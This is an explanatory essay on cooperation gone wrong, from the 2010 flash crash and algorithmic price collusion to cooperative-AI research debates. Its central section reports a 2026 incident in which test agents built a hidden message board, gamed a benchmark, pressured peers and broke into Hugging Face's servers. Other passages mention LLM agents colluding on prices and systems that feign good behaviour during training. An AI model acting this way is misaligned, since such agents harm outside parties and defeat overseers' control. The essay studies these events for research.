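On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares suddenly fell nearly 1,000 points, recovered quickly and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The SEC and the CFTC, which regulate American trading in shares and futures, published their joint findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects the official documents.

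The regulators traced the crash to a large investor who wanted protection against a fall in share prices. At 2:32 p.m. the investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, for a total of about $4.1 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size had taken the same investor more than five hours.

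High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These firms avoid large holdings, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the trading, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster.

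A simple model shows how this feedback works. Let B be the volume per minute from everyone else, and suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k times in the following minute. Volume in minute t is then

V(t) = B + 0.09k·V(t − 1).

Volume settles at about 1.8 times B if k is 5, and at 10 times B if k is 10. If k is above about 11, volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts or the buyers disappear. The regulators drew the related lesson that high volume in volatile periods does not reliably show that a market has enough willing buyers and sellers, as reprinted in the blog post *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010).

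The fall spread because traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Many firms' automated systems paused when prices moved too far, and some firms left the market. Orders to sell shares then met only placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, some as low as one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

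At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the fall in E-mini futures by halting trading in them for five seconds. Sellers eased off, buyers came back, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. Individual shares took longer, and most were trading normally again by about 3 p.m., after firms had checked their data and systems.

These traders were linked but had no agreement to break, so the crash is a near miss only in a loose sense. Most of the rules that caused it were sensible on their own. A seller that keeps to a small share of trading volume normally avoids disturbing the price, a trader with small holdings limits its losses, and a firm that stops when prices look wrong avoids trading on bad data. Together, these rules removed the buyers just as the selling program sped up.

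The pause was in effect a very short clean failure. Nobody could trade E-minis for five seconds, and during that time stopping was better than continuing. That doesn't mean investors would be better off without the market, which lets them protect their savings every day. The lasting damage was also fairly small. Some traders gained much of what others lost, and worries about Greek debt had pushed prices down before the crash began.

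The official account may be incomplete. In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the imbalance that day by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a deception called spoofing. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. Economists disagree about how much difference he made. If it was large, the crash had more to do with ordinary fraud and less with harmless rules that combined badly.

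### Pricing algorithms

Sellers' algorithms can also cooperate too well, by colluding to keep prices high. If that collusion fails cleanly, the sellers compete as usual, which is what buyers want.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs could learn to collude without instructions. Simple reinforcement-learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each tried to raise its own profit and could communicate only through its prices. With two sellers, profits typically rose about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and with four sellers, about 56%.

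The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price too, and both then gradually returned to the high level. This resembles the short, forgiving punishments that work well when agents make errors, so the sellers risked little by colluding. However, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and a real company could hardly afford to price badly for that long. Abada and Lambin (2023) also argue that high prices in such simulations can result from programs exploring too few alternatives, so they are not necessarily evidence of a sophisticated strategy.

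Language models need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market, and the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small, innocent-looking changes to the instructions had a large effect on how high the prices went. The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. A company could therefore end up with a colluding agent without asking for one.

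In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices. Because stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, they used decisions by the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it.

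In an early version of the study, margins rose by 9% on average after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. Better forecasts of demand or wholesale prices should have helped stations without competitors too, so this pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. In the December 2020 version, Assad and colleagues report that in markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. An early estimate of that rise was 28%. The rise took about a year to appear, which would fit software gradually learning to keep prices high. If a station's margin is 10 cents a litre, a 28% rise adds €1.40 to the price of 50 litres.

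This evidence is indirect. The researchers inferred who had the software, did not see how it chose prices, and had no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software company. In a 2023 summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov say only that adoption "may have softened competition".

Whether cooperation does better than a clean failure depends here on whose payoff one counts. In the two-producer market from the earlier retaliation experiment, for example, the buyers' gain is half the square of total output.

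| What the producers do | Producers' joint profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both limit output (cooperation) | 56.3 | 28.1 | 84.4 |
| Both compete (clean failure) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| One overproduces and the other retaliates | 46.5 | 56.4 | 102.9 |

The producers gain 6.3 by cooperating and the buyers lose 21.9. When the cooperation breaks down into retaliation, the producers do worse than if they had never tried to cooperate, but the buyers do better than under ordinary competition. Collusion can therefore do harm even when nothing goes wrong among the producers, and a near miss between them would help everyone else.

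### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It gave each agent a task from a benchmark called ExploitGym and intended them to work in isolation. The agents found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The habit had begun two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run on 12 May could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents came across such notes and started writing their own. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June staff investigated an alert and found agents using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.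 In early July the agents' heavy activity brought down the server. OpenAI's repairs wiped the board and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had built another board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

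The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Thomas Wolf, one of the company's founders, later said the agents stole no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and connected it to the attack the next day.

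### What moved the agents

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often.

Agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated grader would check how they got the answers, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

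Self-interest explains only part of this. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would be useful to the others. Agents assigned to recruit sought out those with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. In the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) calls this "peer altruism" and adds that the agents did not leave the work to others. She also thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. She is judging where the behaviour might lead, since the damage in July was limited.

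Cooperation also broke down at times. Agents got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. Others refused to take part because they recognised the attack was wrong, and one rejected another agent's proposal to email the owner of a dataset and ask for access. But agents could talk each other out of doubts. One stopped because the task did not permit harm to outside systems, then carried on after another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

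The scoring gave an agent little reason to stop. Brad Knox of the University of Texas and two co-authors found that an agent unable to solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which draws on a Fortune article. In the break-even condition, N and M were both zero for the agent, so any chance of success made cheating worthwhile. If success were worth 1 and the penalty for cheating were also 1, the agent would need a better than even chance of success for cheating to be worthwhile. A failed attempt had a very different payoff for Hugging Face, which the score did not include.

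### Near miss or plain misalignment

OpenAI and Hugging Face would clearly have been better off if the agents had been unable to reach each other. Contact between the agents spread the attack from a few of them to about 700. It is less clear how much of the harm would have happened anyway. Single agents made several of the key discoveries, and one had already broken into another outside service on its own. But Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. They also say they can't easily tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

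The simplest reading is that the agents could cooperate but were misaligned. They tried to pass a test by cheating, and working together made them better at it. OpenAI found that cheating and improper probing of computer systems had increased during training, partly because training had rewarded some of it. Models of incompatible commitments or retaliation are not needed to explain what happened, because no deal collapsed at the last moment, nobody carried out a threat, and the agents did not punish each other for defecting.

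The incident does resemble a near miss in two other ways. The agents cooperated at the expense of a company that had no part in the test, much as colluding sellers do. They may also have learned almost the right behaviour. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and it believes they carried this habit into situations where they were supposed to work alone. Helping a colleague who asks for a missing file is usually good behaviour, but the agents could not tell whom they should help or whose instructions they could trust. A model with no inclination to help its peers would have been worse at teamwork but would have had less reason to join in.

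This second reading is plausible but depends on OpenAI's account of its own training, which the outside investigators did not examine. OpenAI asked them to concentrate on a short period and seven questions, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the main model themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of it had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often accepted the agents' view of events. The report was also posted on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, where readers sharply criticised these limits and one argued that nobody should call the inquiry independent. OpenAI did let the investigators return twice, and on the last visit it gave them a much larger set of the agents' records.

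Two later studies have tried to reproduce parts of the incident. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) examines how agents start communicating, and found that one line in their configuration listing a shared message board was enough for them to begin coordinating on it. If the board had no effect, a difference this large from the control condition would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents asked others for help much more often after researchers told them they had been trained to collaborate when helpful. The researchers call this crude evidence that training for teamwork could increase unwanted coordination. The result supports the idea that agents can apply a good habit in the wrong place, though telling a model about its training is not the same as training it.

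### Mechanisms and rates

Case reports can prove that a mechanism exists. The events of July 2026 showed that agents from separate test runs can organise themselves, just as those of 1983 showed that satellites can report an imaginary attack. But readers can learn almost nothing from case reports about how often a mechanism operates, because people write about incidents that were large, strange or frightening, and rarely about a message that an agent ignored or an alarm that an officer dismissed in ten seconds.

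Selection can also work in the other direction, by hiding incidents. The Petrov case became public only in the 1990s, and companies may keep embarrassing incidents to themselves. The worst outcomes might leave nobody to report them, which is partly why every nuclear false alarm on record ended well. The petrol study has much less of this problem, because the researchers analysed a whole national market and could compare stations that used the software with stations that did not.

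Estimating a rate requires a count of all runs, not just more incidents. METR has documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies and wants the companies to record them systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Financiarul, again relying on Fortune, puts the number of similar cases at over 100. If those came from 10,000 comparable runs, about 1% of runs went wrong, and if they came from ten million, about one in 100,000 did. To estimate p (the chance of success) and q (the share of failures that are near misses), researchers would also need to count the runs in which agents could have contacted each other and did nothing harmful.

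Even a well-measured rate may hold only under particular conditions. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model breaks into computer systems while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Errors in the analysis can also mislead. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) applies statistics to messages from another board that OpenAI's agents had used and outside researchers had found in September. Several of its measures first came out as zero, which might have suggested that the agents were not coordinating, but every unexplained zero turned out to be an error in the study's own software.

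## What researchers advise about building more cooperative agents

Nobody yet knows how often attempts at cooperation between AI systems would end in near misses, so advice to developers rests largely on judgement. Researchers who have written about the subject disagree about whether developers should make AI agents better at cooperating if partial success can be worse than failure. None of them cites a survey of experts, so it is hard to tell how common each view is. In *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals*, the Center on Long-Term Risk reports "broad support" for work on safe Pareto improvements among people who have thought a lot about conflict. But this is an impression from conversations, and the Center was advertising a course on the subject.

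AI systems would gain cooperative skills even without such research. OpenAI already trains its models to work with other agents, and any company that sells teams of agents has a reason to do the same. The dispute is therefore mainly about which skills researchers should advance, and when.

### When work on conflict makes a difference

The Center on Long-Term Risk favours work on conflict between AI systems only if two conditions hold. It discusses these conditions in a series of posts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. The last post is *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022).

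Work on reducing conflict between AI systems makes a difference only if two conditions hold. First, the systems must sometimes fail to avoid conflict on their own, even when it is materially costly. Second, intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its overseers want, must be either insufficient to prevent conflict or unnecessary for reducing it. Otherwise, ordinary alignment research would already do everything that work on conflict could do.

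The Center applies these conditions to conflict that the systems' overseers would reject after careful thought. If a government knowingly orders its AI system to start an unjustified war, the problem is the government's motives, which this research does not try to change.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives several reasons why capable systems might still fight. Suppose two systems cannot inspect each other, but each could build a successor that the other could inspect. If building one takes a long time, a system that tries may fall dangerously behind its rival. Both may therefore stay opaque and fight because neither knows how strong or determined the other is. Systems might also become able to start a destructive war well before they can redesign themselves or examine an opponent.

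Conflict may also cost the systems less by their own standards than it costs people. Clifton thinks it unlikely that an agent would lose nothing at all by fighting, but milder preferences of this kind still leave fewer deals that both sides prefer to a fight. Fearon's example of two parties dividing $100 shows how. Each expects $30 from a fight. Now suppose both are spiteful, so that each maximises its own payoff minus s times the other's. Each then needs a share of at least

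(30 + 70s)/(1 + s)

to accept a deal. Without spite (s = 0), both accept any split that gives each at least $30. At s = 0.5, each needs about $43. At s = 1, only an even split is left, and neither side prefers it to fighting. Spite therefore makes other causes of war more dangerous, because a small misjudgement is enough to miss a narrow range of deals.

An example from an online debate among AI researchers shows how intent alignment might not be enough. The leaders of two states leave military planning to AI systems that sincerely try to serve them. Each system recommends committing to retaliate automatically, and honestly tells its leaders that this is the safest policy. Something then triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop it. Both systems are trying to do what their leaders want, but they are bad at bargaining.

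An aligned system should normally check with its overseers before doing anything irreversible. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, it would therefore make an irreversible mistake only if it lacked some cooperative skill or misunderstood its overseers' preferences, and if consulting them also failed to catch the problem. It might misjudge how bad they would consider a particular war, or how they would want to think through a difficult negotiation. Consultation could fail because the system had already persuaded them of its mistaken view, or because an earlier catastrophe had left them unable to intervene.

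Developers would not need intent alignment if they could make a misaligned system less inclined to fight. The Center imagines two AI systems that each guard a vault, where the developers keep whichever one earns more approval. Such competitive training could produce spite, and developers could avoid it even if they could not tell what goals the systems were learning. Similarly, someone who watched human evolution might not have predicted what people would value, but could have predicted that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

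Even with this method, a misaligned system might kill everyone, but the Center hopes it would be less likely to cause something worse than extinction. The method has to work early in training, before the system realizes it is being trained and starts behaving well only to get through training.

### Whether capable agents will cooperate anyway

Allan Dafoe, first author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. If the hypothesis is true, near misses between such systems should be rare, and research on cooperation would matter mainly for earlier, weaker systems.

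Game theory gives the hypothesis some support. Suppose agents know everything relevant about one another, can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can settle a dispute by a shared lottery. They can then reach any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone, and none will have a reason to depart from it. Clifton adds that agents with secrets can also reach an efficient outcome if they can reveal information on condition that the other side accepts a particular agreement. For example, a state could let a rival measure its military strength only after the rival had committed not to exploit what it learned.

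AI systems may be much better placed than governments to do this. A system could make a copy of itself, let the other side's copy inspect it, and allow the copies to send back only what the negotiators need. Two systems could also build a joint successor whose only goal was to carry out their treaty.

But even when a good solution exists, agents that must commit before they know each other's plans can still make incompatible commitments. Clifton suggests that agents could prepare for this by agreeing to move to a second bargaining process if their first commitments clash, then a third if those clash too, and so on. Inspection may also have limits, because the only way to find out how willing a very complex civilisation is to fight might be to run resource-intensive simulations of it.

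### Leaving the problem to aligned AI

Others expect intent alignment to solve most cooperation problems, but Critch (2020) argued in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* that work on aligning a single system with its user does little to prevent human extinction. He scored research areas by their helpfulness, and called the scores "entirely subjective". Preference learning, in which AI systems infer what people want, got 1 out of 10. Reinforcement learning with several agents got only 2, so he was not recommending all research that involves cooperation. He rated computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can combine the preferences of many people or agents, much higher.

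Part of his reasoning was about when companies release AI systems. If a company always waits until its system reaches a fixed level of reliability, better alignment methods lead to an earlier release but not a safer system at release. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in a comment on the post that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a company releases a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. If research raises reliability from 4 to 6, the speed score needed for release falls from 6 to 4, so the company can release a slower but more reliable system. The two men never settled which view was more accurate.

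Critch later illustrated his worry with a story about automated companies. Each board lets its AI chief executive act with fewer and fewer checks, because checking is slow and competitors will not wait. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but they cannot arrange it. The companies come to trade mainly with one another, and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live. Critch saw this as a failure of bargaining between boards.

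Christiano saw a failure of alignment. He argued that an aligned chief executive would explain the situation to its board and look for a way out, and that one that keeps the board content while leading it further from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that tiny shortfalls matter when systems make millions of decisions, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero.

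Critch and Christiano also disagreed about where an extra researcher could do the most good. Critch thought that technology companies would try hard to make their systems do what they wanted, so bargaining between companies or countries needed more help. Christiano replied that few people were working on the hardest alignment problems, and that companies might be satisfied with systems that only looked aligned. Still, Critch described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, which would take skill at both cooperation and alignment to solve, and Christiano said they broadly agreed.

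In the same debate, Vanessa Kosoy suggested that people could leave the design of cooperative AI to the first aligned systems, even if those systems were not very cooperative themselves. They would have a reason to become cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would too.

Carl Shulman argued that a handful of governments and other actors are powerful enough to force a slowdown in AI development. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that uncontrolled competition could kill them along with everyone else, and these actors are few enough to reach an agreement. He thought that reasonably good alignment between each system and its user would remove most of the risk, and that the more important coordination problems were between people, during the development of AI.

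Critch was less confident. He personally estimated the chance of a race between two or more cultures ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI system at 3% or less.

The main argument against leaving cooperation for later is that some early choices may be impossible to undo. Shulman would expect the advisers in the retaliation example to foresee the war and warn their leaders. But leaders might trust a system's judgement about war because it had done well at other things, and competition might give them little time to test it. Once the war had begun, they might also believe the system could fight it better than they could.

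People could also face dangerous choices before any AI system is capable enough to help. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* points out that catastrophic failures of cooperation could occur among people using narrow but powerful AI tools.

The Center accepts that aligned assistants could eventually do much of its research, and recommends giving low priority to questions that can wait. It considers it more urgent to write a manual for overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to forbid. For example, overseers might stop an early system from reasoning about distant superintelligent agents, because it could bind itself to a bad policy before it was wise enough to judge one. The manual would only need to keep early systems from making irreversible mistakes until better advice was available, not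 solve bargaining in general.

### Cooperative skills that also serve coercion

Even research meant to prevent conflict can give agents new ways to cause it. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, covers several dual-use skills, which people or AI systems can use for good or harm. An agent that can bind itself to a course of action can make a reliable promise or a frightening threat. An agent with a good theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, can find out what a partner needs or how to deceive it. The ability to punish helps a group uphold its norms, but it also helps an agent extort others.

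The Foundation extends this warning to almost any skill that gives an agent influence over others. One example is opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what others learn. LOLA, the training method that produced cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, uses opponent shaping. Strong skills of this kind would make a misaligned system much more dangerous, so the Foundation advises great care in advancing them until researchers are confident they can solve alignment.

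Dafoe and colleagues raised a similar concern about coercion in 2020, and a separate one about exclusion. In coercion, an agent uses a cooperative skill against its partner, for example by learning what the partner values and threatening to harm it. Exclusion harms people outside a deal, even if its members treat each other perfectly. The German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software may be an example. Making agents more trustworthy to their partners could reduce coercion but make exclusion worse, because members of a cartel also need to trust one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion, so developers can't simply train agents to do one and not the other.

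If people can't separate the helpful uses of a skill from the harmful ones, they may still be able to choose when to develop it. The Foundation recommends differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies early and delaying those that increase risk. Its example is the seat belt, which would have saved more lives if it had arrived before fast cars.

The earlier division of ten shows why the order could matter. Each agent has committed itself with chance q to taking 6, and both lose 20 if their commitments clash. Now let v be the chance that the agents see the clash coming in time for one of them to accept 4. The expected joint result is

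10 − 50q²(1 − v).

Suppose researchers improve both the ability to commit and the ability to see commitments, but in different orders.

| Stage | Commitment improves first | Visibility improves first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | q = 0.1, v = 0: 9.5 | q = 0.1, v = 0: 9.5 |
| After one improvement | q = 0.6, v = 0: −8.0 | q = 0.1, v = 0.9: 9.95 |
| After both | q = 0.6, v = 0.9: 8.2 | q = 0.6, v = 0.9: 8.2 |

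Both routes end at the same point, but the first passes through a period when the agents would be better off leaving each other alone. The example leaves out the trade that reliable contracts make possible, so it doesn't show that better commitment is harmful overall. It also leaves out the possibility that agents would rush to commit if they knew others could see them do it.

Clifton similarly warns that although perfect commitment and perfect openness might remove some causes of war, a modest gain in either could make war worse. For instance, if threats became more credible, agents could make more of them, and some targets would refuse to comply. As with the hump-shaped curve for alignment research, partial progress would then be more dangerous than either no progress or complete success.

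This advice is hard to apply because people may not recognise a protective technology until they have seen the accidents it prevents. The Foundation says that the right order for cooperative AI is not yet clear, and asks its students to suggest which problems researchers should solve soon and which they should delay. It advises researchers to consider the risks before starting or publishing research and to consult colleagues who work on safety, since publication is often irreversible.

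### Evidence that could change each side's mind

The first disagreement is about whether agents get better at avoiding conflict as they become more capable. The super-cooperative hypothesis would be stronger if more capable agents from different developers avoided costly clashes more reliably, especially in unfamiliar games where a clash is worse than no deal. So far, Cobben and colleagues have found no consistent improvement with capability, and in their version of Chicken the models crashed more often when the prompt described an agreement. But someone who expects cooperation only from much more advanced systems could reasonably consider this weak evidence.

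The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but DiGiovanni thinks it unclear whether general progress will teach them to reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes plans to test whether models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later. The tests focus on clear mistakes, so that a bad result doesn't depend on a disputed theory of bargaining. If capable models almost never made these mistakes, the case for work specifically on conflict would be weaker. If the best models often made them, that would be a reason not to leave the problem to the models.

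Researchers also disagree about how far they can advance cooperative skills without also advancing coercive ones. They could test this by training agents in one skill, such as modelling a partner, then measuring how much more the agents earn together and how much more they gain by deceiving or threatening partners. If joint earnings rose a lot while gains from deception and threats barely changed, that would support advancing the skill now. If both rose together in many settings, the Cooperative AI Foundation's caution would seem more justified.

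Different skills may have different effects. The flexible agents of Stastny and colleagues avoided many fights by recognising a second fairness rule, which did not require them to get better at hurting anyone. But a stubborn partner could exploit them more easily, so this skill puts the agent that has it at risk rather than others.

The remaining disagreement is about whether developers can still shape a misaligned system's attitude to conflict. A useful experiment would reward some agents for beating their rivals and others for their own scores, then give both groups new partners and goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes research on part of this question, whether training on games where one player's gain is the other's loss makes a model spiteful elsewhere. The Center had not published the results when it wrote the review.

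If spite spread to new settings and survived further training, developers would have a strong reason to avoid such games. If it disappeared quickly, competitive training would be less dangerous than the Center fears. But the Center would also have less reason to hope it could shape a misaligned system, because a peaceful disposition might disappear just as quickly.

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Developers can partly control this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, later work at Anthropic found the method effective. The Center has since published a paper on a confounding factor in such results. Success with present models would not prove that a disposition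 survives in a system that deliberately behaves well to get through training.

### Changes of priority in 2025 and 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk has changed its emphasis considerably since it set out its conditions. Its *2025 Plans* devoted most of its research effort to experiments with language models, partly to build closer relations with AI companies and government safety institutes. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. By the end of that year, the Center's two main programmes were on how undesirable personas arise in language models and on safe Pareto improvements.

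The Center on Long-Term Risk narrowed the first programme to malevolent personas in 2026, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. In the second, it published a new research agenda in April, reported its first tests of models and began building a benchmark of how well models understand safe Pareto improvements. The Center's *Research overview* now calls its 2020 page on priorities outdated, but says its research agenda from the same year still influences the work.

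The Center on Long-Term Risk also studies how its own advice could go wrong. Its *Summer Update 2025* warns that many intuitive ways to reduce s-risks backfire, and describes work on tools for deciding which measures to use and when. The Center has also examined cases where efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them. This brings it closer to the Cooperative AI Foundation's concern with timing.

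The Foundation has shown no equally clear change of direction. It helped fund the Center's research on spite, and Tilli's list of agent properties draws on a 2025 workshop. Both fit the Foundation's advice to understand risky traits before making agents more capable.

The Center on Long-Term Risk put the total effort on safe Pareto improvements at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers. It said in its summer update that limited capacity was the main obstacle to progress.
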